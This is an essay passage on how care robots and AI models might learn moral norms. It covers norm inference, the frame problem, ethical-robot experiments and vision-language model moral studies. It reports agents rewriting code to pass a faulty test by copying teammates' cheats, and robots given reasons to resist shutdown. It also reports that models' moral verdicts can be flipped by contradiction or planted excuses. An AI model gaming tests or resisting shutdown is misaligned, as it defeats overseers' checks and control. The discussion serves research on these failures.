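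The severity of the problem depends a lot on which reward the designers choose. Under the homeostatic rule, a robot whose battery is exactly at its set point has nothing to gain by staying on, since its drive can only rise and at best fall back again. A robot with a low battery could still earn a reward for charging, so it might try to delay being switched off until it had finished. A robot that maximises empowerment has a reason to resist at almost any time, because being off leaves it with only one possible future.

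Empathy doesn't obviously help, and it could make matters worse. If the man's hunger counts in the robot's drive and he is waiting for his lunch, the robot can expect a reward for feeding him. Someone who tries to switch the robot off at noon would be keeping it from that reward, which would be larger the more heavily its designers had weighted the man's needs.

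## Learning norms from other people's reactions

A care robot whose drive includes the elderly man's hunger has a reason to feed him, but that reason wouldn't stop it taking the food from a neighbour's fridge. To live among people, the robot also has to learn norms, the shared expectations about what people may and may not do. Norms can forbid acts that physically hurt nobody, such as reading the man's letters, and allow acts that do hurt, such as giving him an injection.

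People usually react when someone breaks a norm, which gives a robot evidence about norms that it can't get from anyone's temperature or energy level. Burr and Keeling, in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, suggest that emotional feedback from peers can be an approximate sign of whether one's actions are socially acceptable. The learner can use this feedback without first building a detailed model of the society it lives in.

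### One agent hits another

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a sensory-motor perspective on intrinsically moral agents*, describe how a robot might learn from such reactions. In their example, the robot watches two agents, who could be people or other robots. Agent 1 hits Agent 2, who cries out or grimaces. The watching robot takes this as a sign of harm, works out that Agent 1 caused the harm, and enters a state that functions as anger or compassion. It then decides whether to step in, perhaps by reproaching Agent 1 or blocking the next blow.

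They think the robot would need seven competencies:

1. Values of its own, based on its body and internal condition.
2. Development, so that it takes on moral values gradually through dealings with people.
3. Social emotions, such as shame and pride.
4. Observational learning, so that it can learn from what others do to each other.
5. Causal perception, to see who did what to whom.
6. Knowledge of the consequences of actions, which it can use to choose between outcomes.
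7. An understanding of other agents' goals, so that it can tell help from hindrance.

The emotions are the part they specify most fully. An emotional state $E$ consists of four numbers, for hope, fear, relief and frustration. Its valence $V$, meaning how good or bad the state is overall, adds the pleasant numbers and subtracts the unpleasant ones:

$$V(E) = v \cdot E, \qquad v = (1, -1, 1, -1)$$

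A robot with 0.5 of hope, 0.2 of fear, no relief and 0.1 of frustration has a valence of 0.5 − 0.2 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.2. After an event, the new valence is the valence of what happened minus the valence of what the robot expected:

$$V(E_{t+1}) = V(E_t) - V(E'_t)$$

Suppose the robot expects praise worth 0.8 for a lift and receives praise worth only 0.2. Its new valence is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which amounts to disappointment. If it expects a scolding worth −0.8 and gets one worth −0.2, its new valence is −0.2 − (−0.8) = +0.6, which amounts to relief.

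Balkenius and colleagues relate this equation to reinforcement learning, where such gaps correct the learner's estimates, as they did for the robot that learned to let go. The equation makes sense for that purpose, but the robot shouldn't use the gap itself to judge its conduct. If the family scolds it equally hard every day, it will come to expect the scolding and the gap will shrink to zero, even though its lifts are as rough as ever.

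The equation also doesn't quite fit their own account of emotions. They say receiving more praise than expected can turn into embarrassment, which they class as a negative emotion. But the equation puts a robot that expects 0.2 and receives 0.8 at +0.6.

They define shame as the expectation of social punishment, such as contempt, and pride as the expectation of social reward. This makes shame easy to build, but makes it depend on the expectation of being found out. A robot that left the man uncovered while he was asleep and nobody else was home would expect no contempt and so feel no shame. It could behave well in front of witnesses without understanding why covering him matters.

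Observational learning lets the robot learn that hitting is bad without hitting anyone. When Agent 1 hits Agent 2 and Agent 2 reacts badly, the robot lowers the expected value of hitting, as it would if it had hit Agent 2 itself. It can also lower its opinion of Agent 1 and watch that agent more closely in future. How it should judge Agent 2 is less clear. Balkenius and colleagues point out that it might raise Agent 2's value to compensate for the blow, or lower it because Agent 2 is the kind of agent that gets hit. Nothing in the outline rules out the second response, which would teach the robot to look down on victims.

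A homunculus could easily be hidden in the process of assigning responsibility. They answer that people see causes in simple movements by following strict visual rules, which engineers could copy. In one experiment they cite, people watched a cylinder, a cone and a dangerous fireball move about and judged which of two actions was worse. A model based on physical factors such as force, distance and contact predicted 80% of their choices. Detecting force and contact takes no knowledge of good and bad, so this part of assigning responsibility passes the homunculus test.

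However, an injection from a nurse can also involve force, contact and a cry of pain. The robot might use its seventh competency to work out that the nurse is trying to help, but it would still have to learn that patients may refuse help. And if a thief empties the man's wallet while he is asleep, there is no reaction for the robot to learn from.

The outline reports no working robot, simulation or experiment, although it draws on earlier work on separate parts of the proposed system, such as detecting facial expressions and regulating a robot's arousal with a person's help. Balkenius and colleagues also say that their first robot, which would lack language, couldn't learn some norms. In some communities, for example, raising a flag upside down is a terrible thing to do, but the robot would struggle to see what the flag stands for, who was responsible, or exactly what had upset people.

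### What counts as knowing a norm

In 2018 Matthias Rolf and Nigel Crook, who had proposed the robot that sets its own goals, and Jochen Steil published a roadmap called *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI*. They argue that machine ethics has spent too much effort on dilemmas that people themselves disagree about. They would rather ask what behaviour is socially acceptable than what is ideally ethical. Their robot would start from social rewards, and an intermediate layer of "needs" would connect those rewards to goals the robot could pursue and communicate. Like the outline, the roadmap mainly sets out questions for future experiments.

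Social acceptability is a more practical target than an ideal ethics because the robot can get evidence about it all day. The man, his family and his nurses react to hundreds of small things the robot does, but nobody can regularly tell it whether those things are right by the standards of an ideal ethics.

Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, describe in more detail what the robot would have to acquire. They divide moral competence into a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgment (with or without emotion), moral decision-making, and communication, such as criticising and apologising. People's norms have three features that a robot would need to reproduce:

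- They depend on context. Undressing the man is fine at bath time and wrong when visitors are in the room.
- People keep updating them, by noticing what others expect, what they punish and how reliably they comply.
- They form a flexible hierarchy. "Knock before entering" serves "be polite to the elderly", which serves respect, and the order of importance can change with the situation. If the man has fallen, the robot shouldn't wait for an answer to its knock.

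Malle and Scheutz thought in 2015 that AI could already manage this in a limited setting, and their example was elderly home care.

They also show why seeing who caused what isn't enough to assign blame. In one example, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people judge that she did it intentionally. If we learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, her act looks like a mistake. If we learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, it looks intentional, but we know her reason. Her movements are the same in each version, so a robot that only tracked movements would blame her equally in all three.

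Balkenius and colleagues treat social emotions as central to moral behaviour, while Malle and Scheutz doubt that a robot needs to feel anything. Malle and Scheutz argue that if a robot reduced people's pain by carefully considering their states, few people would insist that it wasn't acting morally. On this view, a robot needs human experience of social life, rather than pain, to learn norms. It has to be among people who correct it, and their corrections have to change what it does next.

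This is plausible for behaviour, but Malle and Scheutz aim to describe what ordinary people expect of each other, without settling what "true" moral competence is. They note that a robot might upset people by assigning blame coldly and may need to express its judgments with suitable intensity. A robot could learn to sound outraged without understanding why outrage was warranted.

### How to infer a rule from a few examples

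Many norms are subtler than anything adults tell children. People often think it is wrong to cause a bad outcome but not wrong, or less wrong, to let it happen, and hardly anyone teaches this distinction explicitly. Some researchers attribute this distinction to emotion and others to an innate moral grammar. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues propose instead that people infer it statistically from the examples they meet.

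They rely on the size principle, which May (2023) explains with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend has five dice, with 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 sides. She picks one at random, rolls it 12 times, and gets a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence with the ten-sided one. The probability of each particular result is 1/6 with the smallest die and 1/10 with the largest, so the whole series is $(10/6)^{12}$, or about 460, times more likely with the smallest die. Across all five dice, the probability that she picked the six-sided one is about 83%.

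The same reasoning works for rules. If a rule $h$ forbids $|h|$ kinds of conduct, and each of $n$ examples is a random pick from them, then

$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(h) \times \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

as long as $h$ forbids everything in the examples. If it doesn't, its probability drops to zero.

Suppose the care robot hears the man's family tell carers off about his privacy, and considers two possible rules. The narrow rule is "don't expose him". It forbids opening his door while he is undressed, pulling off his blanket, lifting his nightshirt in front of a visitor, and photographing him in bed. The wide rule is "don't let him be exposed". It forbids the same four acts and four failures to act, such as not replacing a blanket that has slipped off. The robot starts with no preference between the rules, and it hears the family tell carers off only for things they did.

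| Tellings-off, all for acts | Odds of narrow to wide | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

After three examples, the robot is fairly confident that the rule covers only what carers do, not what they fail to do, although nobody has told it so. If the family then scolds a carer for ignoring a slipped blanket, that reaction rules out the narrow rule.

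People seem to learn in a similar way. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, people who saw examples in which someone's action caused a bad outcome applied the rule to other harmful actions, but not to people who had failed to prevent the outcome. Ayars and Nichols (2017) note in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough. The size principle alone doesn't explain this, since one example makes our robot only 67% confident that the rule is narrow. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to concern acts because most of the rules they have learned do. If the robot had found nine in ten earlier rules to be narrow, it would start at odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a narrow rule, and one example would raise them to 18 to 1, or 95%.

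This kind of learning needs no inner judge. The family's scolding supplies the judgment that something is forbidden, so no part of the robot has to know why exposing the man is bad. The robot has to keep a list of possible rules, count what each one forbids, and multiply. It also has to recognise a case of exposure when it sees one, which is a hard problem of its own, and someone has to give it a suitable list of possible rules or a way to generate them.

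The inference is reliable only if the examples are a random selection of what the rule forbids. Families notice a carer pulling off a blanket more easily than a carer failing to replace one. If they never notice omissions, three reprimands for acts are equally likely under both rules, and the odds should stay at 1 to 1. A robot that ignored this would conclude too quickly that it may leave the man uncovered as long as somebody else uncovered him. This would be a serious mistake, because much of good care consists of not neglecting things. May makes a similar point about ordinary life, where people often wrong each other through unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays.

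Nichols, in *Rational rules*, also gives a statistical account of how people come to believe that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. This assumption is reasonable for a child whose parents are nearby, but risky for Rolf and Crook's robot, which had never heard anyone forbid injuring the neighbours' dog.

Inferring a rule also doesn't give the robot a reason to obey it. Designers could build in a disposition to follow whatever rules the people around it enforce. This disposition is simple enough to pass the homunculus test because it involves no view about which rules are good. For the same reason, the robot would follow bad rules if the people around it enforced them.

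### Learning from bad company

May objects to Nichols that the learner's evidence is mainly what parents or society consider a violation, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. This is a version of Boyles's objection to bottom-up learning. Balkenius and colleagues see the same problem in their own proposal and ask how good humans would be as models.

Better statistics alone wouldn't make a robot learn norms the way people do. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) studied rules that apply to some groups and not others. In their study, 480 adults and 120 children saw people from one of two unfamiliar groups break an unfamiliar rule. Adults and children of seven or eight used the statistical evidence to decide whether the rule covered only that group or everyone. Children of five or six tended to apply it to everyone regardless of the evidence.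 Both adults and children chose inclusive rules more often than an unbiased statistical model predicts.

Partington and colleagues take this as evidence that people can acquire narrow norms without any tribal bias. But it also suggests a risk for robot builders. If a household objects to rudeness towards the family but never towards the cleaner, a robot may reason soundly from what it sees and conclude that it can be rude to the cleaner.

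*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides experimental evidence of how quickly bad conduct can spread among artificial agents. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 coding agents, which are software rather than robots with bodies. Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that correct code was bound to fail. Its instructions were not to tailor its code to the test, and to stop and report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

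When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Agents copied it much less often when the record marked it as rejected, but most still copied it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A learner that uses the size principle would treat a rejected cheat as a clear example of what the rule forbids, but many of these agents seem to have treated it as a demonstration of how to pass the test.

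A care robot that sees a man's nephew yank him upright and get scolded for it may learn that yanking is forbidden, or it may learn that yanking is quick. Balkenius and colleagues cite an experiment by Albert Bandura in which young children who watched an adult attack a doll, which couldn't cry out, were then more aggressive towards it themselves.

Vaid's experiments don't show that agents acquire lasting bad norms, because the models' internal settings never changed and the agents were responding to what they had just read. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The figure fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

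The models also differed a great deal. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. When Vaid gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a record that included an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So an agent can read about its teammates' misconduct without joining in. However, Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

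### Choosing whom to learn from

One way to protect a learner is to have it choose its teachers more carefully. Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, holds that people become good partly by imitating good people. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has built a moral theory on such exemplars. She holds that we first identify them through admiration and only later learn what makes them good, much as people could point to water long before they knew its chemistry. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2019), by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues, puts part of this idea into formal logic, with a machine that learns traits from agents it admires.

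A robot that had to recognise good character before it could admire anyone would need a homunculus. A simpler robot could admire whichever carer upsets the man least. If he cries out in 1 of 50 lifts with one carer and 1 of 4 with another, the robot copies the first. This method requires only counting, but it selects for gentle lifting, so the robot might copy a gentle carer who steals.

People seem to consider character when they judge actions. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) describes informal polls of philosophy students about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In one case, you can stop it by beckoning a man to step onto the track, where it will kill him. Between 60% and 70% of students say you shouldn't. In another case, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a bystander will misread your wave, step onto it and die. Here 70% to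 90% say you should wave. One person dies and five live in both cases, but when students imagine that their roommate did it, most say they would have less trust in a roommate who beckoned, while the most common answer about one who waved is that their trust wouldn't change.

Railton suggests that people judge such cases partly by imagining what kind of person would do the thing. If so, a robot that only records which acts draw protest would miss part of what people are protesting.

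### What a well-brought-up robot would need

Railton also replies more directly to the worry about bad company, arguing that children don't simply absorb what adults accept. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures question authority figures' rules that they think are harmful or unfair, and give those reasons. They also try to stop others from doing wrong, and share their gains with a partner whom an adult has treated unfairly. Railton explains this without assuming a built-in moral code. Children begin by trusting people, because otherwise they couldn't learn from them, but withdraw that trust when experience counts against it. They also learn to see situations from other people's positions. Railton thinks machines could start with similar curiosity and revisable trust, but claims no expertise in how to build them.

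The reply is incomplete because, as Railton acknowledges, children also come to favour their own group. A robot could also recognise that a rule hurts the man without counting that against the rule. Railton's machine would give other people's goals "intrinsic weight" when evaluating what to do. Yoshida and Man set the same kind of weight by hand when they coupled one agent's drive to another's hunger, so a robot that learns norms would still need that weight.

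With such a weight, however, the robot would have two sources of evidence that can conflict. Suppose three carers approve of a brisk lift that distresses the man being lifted. If each carer's approval is worth 0.5 and his distress is worth −1, a robot that adds up the reactions gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and learns the brisk lift. If his distress counts double, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the robot has a reason to question what the carers accept. It would also have a reason to stop a nurse from giving him an injection, unless it had learned a norm that permits injections with his consent. The robot can therefore use the man's reactions to detect a bad norm, though it may misread them without good norms to guide it. If he has given up complaining, the robot has only the carers' approval to learn from.

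May describes how people can also get beyond what their society accepts by noticing inconsistencies. Many Americans who disapproved of same-sex relationships found that they loved and respected a gay child or friend, and asked themselves how they could accept that person's relationship and reject others like it. A robot that had learned to knock for the man's daughter but not for the cleaner could ask what the difference was. But it could remove the inconsistency by knocking for neither, and May's account of reasoning doesn't by itself explain why people so often chose the more generous answer.

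Vaid's results suggest that timing matters too. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record carried no labels, but 82% cheated if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. By analogy, a nurse might influence a robot more by objecting to a rough lift on the first day than by objecting after the household has got used to it.

In the essay *Raising Good Robots* (2017), the philosopher Regina Rini points out that people already teach morality to new minds when they bring up children. Parents can't guarantee the result. They correct their children and argue with them, and eventually have to live with adults who disagree with them about some things. Rini thinks we should expect something similar from robots that learn morality among us.

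A robot that learns from people's reactions may pick up bad norms from the people around it. Children face the same risk, and nobody thinks they should learn no morals because some families are cruel. But a manufacturer can copy one robot's bad norms into robots in thousands of homes. Before doing so, it could at least test the robot in staged situations where the carers approve of something that the person in the bed objects to.

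## Recognising a moral situation

A robot could learn good norms for several situations and still do harm by mistaking one for another. A care robot might find an elderly man lying on the living room rug. He may have fallen, or he may be doing his physiotherapy stretches or playing trains with his granddaughter. If he has broken a hip, the robot should call for help and not move him. If he is stretching or playing, it should leave him alone. Hoisting him into his chair in the middle of the game would humiliate him in front of the child.

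The learners described so far mostly did not have to recognise a moral situation for themselves. Yoshida and Man's agents received each other's hunger as a number, and the robot that inferred a rule about privacy already had information on which acts counted as exposing someone.

### Does moral learning inherit all of AI?

The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011) that ethical behaviour is extremely hard to automate, because it requires "solving all of AI" and because even that might not be enough. The case for saying that it requires all of AI goes roughly like this:

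1. A robot reliably acts rightly only if it notices the facts that matter morally in its situation.
2. Any kind of fact can matter morally in some situation.
3. So a robot that is to act rightly everywhere must be able to notice any kind of fact and see how it bears on what the robot is doing.
4. That takes general perception, common sense and a sense of what is relevant, which together make up most of what AI researchers have been trying to build.

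The claim that any fact can matter is hard to dispute. A slipper lying by the door suggests that the man tripped. If he takes blood thinners, a bump on the head is an emergency. If he said on Tuesday that he would start his exercises this week, he is probably fine. None of these facts looks like a moral one, and nobody could have listed them all beforehand.

The argument is weakest at the word "everywhere". Miles Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) concludes that machine ethics can't guarantee ethical behaviour, given the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world, but that it may make such behaviour more likely in some situations. A robot that only has to do better in some situations needs much less than all of AI. Even if right action everywhere did require general understanding, it wouldn't follow that a robot needs that understanding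 before it can start learning. Children start learning right from wrong long before they understand most of what goes on around them.

### The frame problem

The sense of relevance is the hardest item on that list, and researchers have argued about it since 1969 as the frame problem. It began as a technical puzzle about logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains with a red object in a house. A program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving it changes its position. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. We would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but the program can infer only its position, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

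The programmer can add a statement for each thing that an action doesn't change. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, that takes almost $M \times N$ statements, so a robot with 50 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 50,000. Researchers eventually found compact ways to say that everything stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the encyclopedia, this version of the problem is more or less solved.

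Philosophers saw a wider problem behind it, which is how a robot could know which of its beliefs to recheck after it acts, without going through all of them. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the teapot stays where it was, but a spoon in the cup moves too. Most programs update whatever the action directly concerns and leave the rest, which works only until a side effect matters. In the living room, the robot might push the man's walking frame aside to get a better look at him. It would record that the frame has moved, but it might miss that the man, even if he was only stretching, can no longer get up by himself.

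Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't help much, because relevance depends on the context. The toy train matters in one way if the man is playing and in another if he tripped over it, and the robot needs clues like the train to work out which is true. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because the robot can recognise each context only by its relevant features, and can pick out those features only by recognising a broader context first. This closely resembles Ryle's regress of rules. Adding a "relevance finder" to stop the regress would create another homunculus, because that component would need to understand the situation before it could help the robot understand it.

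One reply is that people don't solve the problem perfectly either. They overlook consequences that they had all the information to foresee, as beginners at chess often do. Jerry Fodor, who thought that anything could be relevant to anything, answered that this only shifts the question to how people decide when to stop thinking, which we still don't know.

That is a fair complaint about an explanation of the human mind, but it matters less to an engineer, who needs the robot to stop thinking at a reasonable point but doesn't need a theory of what makes a point reasonable. The problem is worst for a machine that stores its knowledge as a long list of sentences and reasons from them, which is how AI researchers expected to build robots at the time. A trained network has no such list to search, though some philosophers argue that a version of the problem arises there too.

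In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons even find some support for learning in the frame problem. They argue that it favours the view that no set of exceptionless principles fully captures morality, and that people can master morality without one. If so, the frame problem is more damaging to a top-down robot, which needs principles that already specify what is relevant, than to a bottom-up learner. The learner can at least take people as its example, although their success doesn't show how a machine could do the same.

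*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests 13 language models on a version of the problem. The model plays a city guide directing a visitor to the library. It receives ten facts, including a broken-down car, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in bloom, and has to identify which of them affect the route. Then a path closes, and the visitor wants to go on to a museum by train. Oka ran each model five times and marked the answers out of 60. Several commercial models consistently scored high, while the results of the small open models varied.

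So some language models can sort facts by relevance when somebody has listed the facts for them, but nobody provides such a list in the living room. Relevance also depends on what one cares about. One of Oka's ten facts is that an apartment building could collapse at any moment. Someone planning a route would avoid that building's street. A decent guide would also want to warn the people inside, but none of the six marking criteria concerns that.

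### A robot with two places to go

Designers can avoid much of the frame problem by limiting the situations a robot has to handle. Chess programmers know in advance everything that could be relevant to a game, and designers of a robot with a narrow enough job might know nearly everything that could be relevant to it.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, tried this with two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot stood in for a human. The other had an "Ethical Layer", which checks possible actions before the robot carries them out. The arena contained two tables, and the researchers labelled one of them dangerous. About once a second, the robot did the following:

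1. It guessed which table the "human" was heading for, by comparing the direction of the human's gaze with the direction of each table.
2. It listed up to five places where it could go itself, namely the two tables and three points along the human's path, and dropped any point that it couldn't reach before the human did.
3. It simulated going to each place. In the simulation both robots walk in straight lines and stop if they come within half a metre of each other.
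4. It scored each outcome by how far the human and the robot ended up from the dangerous table, and by whether the robot had obeyed any order from the human.
5. It went to the place with the best score, provided that this was clearly better than the next best.

The scoring followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety last. Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments with the same code. When nobody was in danger and the robot had no order, it turned away from the dangerous table. When the human ordered it to go there, it went. When the human walked towards danger, the robot got in the way, although this took it closer to the danger than the human ever came. In the last experiment the robot also had an order to go to the safe table. It blocked the human first, then carried out the order.

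Almost all of the perception came from outside the robot. Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on both robots' helmets, the robot listened for only two possible sentences, and it never had to work out what makes a place dangerous. Its measure of the human's safety was

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

where $d$ is the human's predicted distance in metres from the dangerous table. At the table itself, $s$ is about 0.08. One metre away, it is more than 0.999. If the man on the rug had collapsed one metre from the dangerous table, this robot would therefore rate him as almost perfectly safe. And because he wasn't moving, it would consider only the two tables as places to go.

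Vanderelst and Winfield would reply that a robot's model of people needs only as much detail as its job requires. They mention RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable someone is while it lifts her out of bed. RIBA's job is very close to our care robot's, and it is good evidence that engineers can solve a perception problem for one job without solving perception in general. But a home is much less predictable than an arena, because grandchildren, neighbours and dogs come in, and nobody can say beforehand which of them will matter.

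The robot also didn't learn its morals, so it can only support the claim about perception. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield calls an earlier version "an ethical zombie" because it can only follow hard-coded rules for minimising harm and can't justify its decisions afterwards. Winfield still counts it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme because it simulates and evaluates consequences. That seems generous, since Moor's preferred test was to ask a robot for its justification.

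### One line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), the same kind of robot helps a human, again played by a second robot, win a guessing game. The arena now has two buttons on the floor, and a player presses one by walking onto it. One button earns a reward and the other a penalty, and only the robot knows which is which. It can do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button, and it assumes the human will go wherever it points.

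The robot uses the formula for $s$ again, except that $d$ is now the distance from the wrong button. This gives a score for the human, $q_h$, and one for the robot itself, $q_e$. A single line of code then determines how desirable an action is:

- For an ethical robot, $q = q_h$.
- For a competitive robot, $q = q_e$.
- For an aggressive robot, $q = -q_h$.

If we suppose that the buttons are 1.5 metres apart, the scores for the most important options come out as follows.

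| The human is walking to | The robot's option | Human's final distance from the wrong button | Ethical score | Aggressive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong button | Do nothing | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| The wrong button | Point to the correct one | 1.5 m | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| The correct button | Do nothing | 1.5 m | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| The correct button | Point to the wrong one | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |

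The robots behaved as expected from these scores. The ethical robot waved its arms to redirect the human when she was going the wrong way, and otherwise kept still. The aggressive robot kept still while the human made a mistake, and misdirected her when she was about to win. The competitive robot walked to the winning button, blocking the human if she was heading there too.

The aggressive robot predicts the human's movements exactly as well as the ethical one, so the ability to predict doesn't give either robot its values. Similarly, Yoshida and Man's agents gained no values from sensing a partner's hunger. The same is true of perception in general. If a robot can tell that the man on the rug has fallen and can't reach his phone, it has information that a burglar could use to rob him.

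Vanderelst and Winfield worry about manufacturers, careless users and above all hackers. They think these risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. A robot without explicit ethics can also be hacked, but they argue it is much harder to turn into a weapon because it has no small set of rules to reverse. Bottom-up learning doesn't necessarily remove this weakness, since the designer's −1 in the robot that learned to let go was also a single number.

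Values and prediction aren't completely separate, though. The researchers had the robot predict distances from a button because they already knew this distance was what mattered in the game. In a living room, deciding what to predict is a large part of the moral problem.

### What current models see, and what they do with it

In 2018, when Pitti proposed raising robots without ethical rules, perception was the obvious obstacle to robots learning morals. Vision-language models have since removed much of that obstacle. A current model could probably easily describe a photograph of an old man on a rug with a toy train beside him. Some robots now run on related models that turn camera images and spoken instructions directly into movements.

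Three studies from 2026 suggest that the difficulty has shifted from perception to judgement. Models often register what is in a picture, but it influences their moral verdicts too little or in the wrong way.

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same moral dilemmas in words and in pictures. Their software produced 84,240 examples, each drawn in the style of a video game with the dilemma's text printed in the image. A model received a short written version, its own written description of the picture, or the picture itself.

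In one test, the researchers varied how many people an action would save and how many it would sacrifice, from one saved for ten lost to ten saved for one lost. When the dilemma was presented in text, LLaMA-3.2-90B acted about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. When it was presented as a picture, the model acted between 30% and 35% of the time at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B hardly ever acted when given the text and nearly always did when given the picture. Its answers were also more selfish with pictures, where a personal benefit raised its odds of acting by about 58%, compared with lowering them by about 16% in text.

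Poor vision doesn't seem to explain this, because all the models could read the printed text almost perfectly, and on the numbers test most of them did about as well with their own descriptions as with the written version. So they had taken in the information, and they used it better once it was in words. A robot might therefore do better if it described the scene to itself before judging it. This wouldn't fix everything, because some models became more willing to use people as a means when they worked from descriptions.

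When models were shown pictures, they stopped preferring to save the young over the old. Yang and colleagues also count this as a failure, though older people may disagree.

These models are older than today's best, and some results suggest that the gap can shrink. Gemini-2.5-flash weighed the numbers fairly consistently in words and pictures, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller one. But even Gemini, which often refused to answer the written dilemmas, almost never refused when they were presented as pictures.

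*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the care robot's problem. It pairs 8,444 images with 21,977 possible actions, usually several per image. Three people rated each action from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable), and said whether their judgment depended on the text, the image or both. The image played a part in judgments of about 82% of the actions. For example, accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger sounds risky, but people rated it as neutral when the picture showed someone visibly overheated, a concerned older adult and a public place in daylight.

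Every model scored about 0.94 on a common measure of overall ranking quality, where 1 is perfect. Park and colleagues then took pairs of actions for the same image, with average human ratings at least one point apart, and checked whether the models put them in the right order. The models did so only 53% to 62% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. The second test is the one that matters for our robot, which faces one scene and has to choose between asking the man if he is all right, lifting him and walking past.

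The models' explanations were misleading too. They often described the image, but when the researchers removed it, the models' verdicts rarely changed. If a care robot mentions the toy train when it explains why it left the man alone, that is weak evidence that the train affected its decision.

All the images in MM-SCALE came from two image generators, and the raters were English speakers from Britain and the United States, so the exact figures may not apply to real homes or to other countries. However, accuracy on pairs was low for images from both generators.

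The remaining study, *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tests whether a model's moral verdicts are stable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 23 openly available models judged moral situations shown in pictures and text, then tried to change those verdicts without changing anything morally relevant. On average, 40.3% of the verdicts flipped.

| What the researchers did | Verdicts that changed, on average |
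|---|---|
| Made the model's answer begin with the opposite verdict | 62.8% |
| Contradicted the model, up to five times | 59.1% |
| Added an invented cultural, historical or legal excuse | 42.5% |
| Printed such an excuse in the picture | 24.7% |
| Put a symbol such as a tick or a cross in the picture | 12.5% |

Larger models didn't reliably change their verdicts less often. Gemma-3-27b, for instance, reversed its verdict about 90% of the time when contradicted. Some reversals may be improvements, since the study compares each verdict with the model's own earlier one, which may have been wrong. People in the house are unlikely to write the beginning of the robot's answers for it, but they will certainly contradict it.

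Suppose the robot judges that the man has fallen, and his nephew says, "He's fine, he's only exercising." If that is true, the robot should revise its judgment. It should not do so if the nephew says instead that old people expect to be left on the floor for a while. A robot that learns norms from people's reactions has to be open to correction, but this also lets people talk it out of a correct judgment. It therefore has to determine whether the nephew has given it new information about the situation or is only pressing it to judge the same situation differently.

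### What has to come first

None of the three studies put its models in a robot. The models had to judge a single picture, whereas a robot can walk round the sofa, wait ten seconds, or ask the man if he is all right, so it has much less to recognise. Suppose ignoring a fall does 100 points of harm and asking an unnecessary question does 1 (the numbers are invented). If the probability that he has fallen is $p$, walking past does $100p$ points of harm on average, so the robot should ask whenever $p$ is above 1%. It only has to notice that a person is on the floor and that a fall is a real possibility, without knowing whether he is stretching, playing or hurt.

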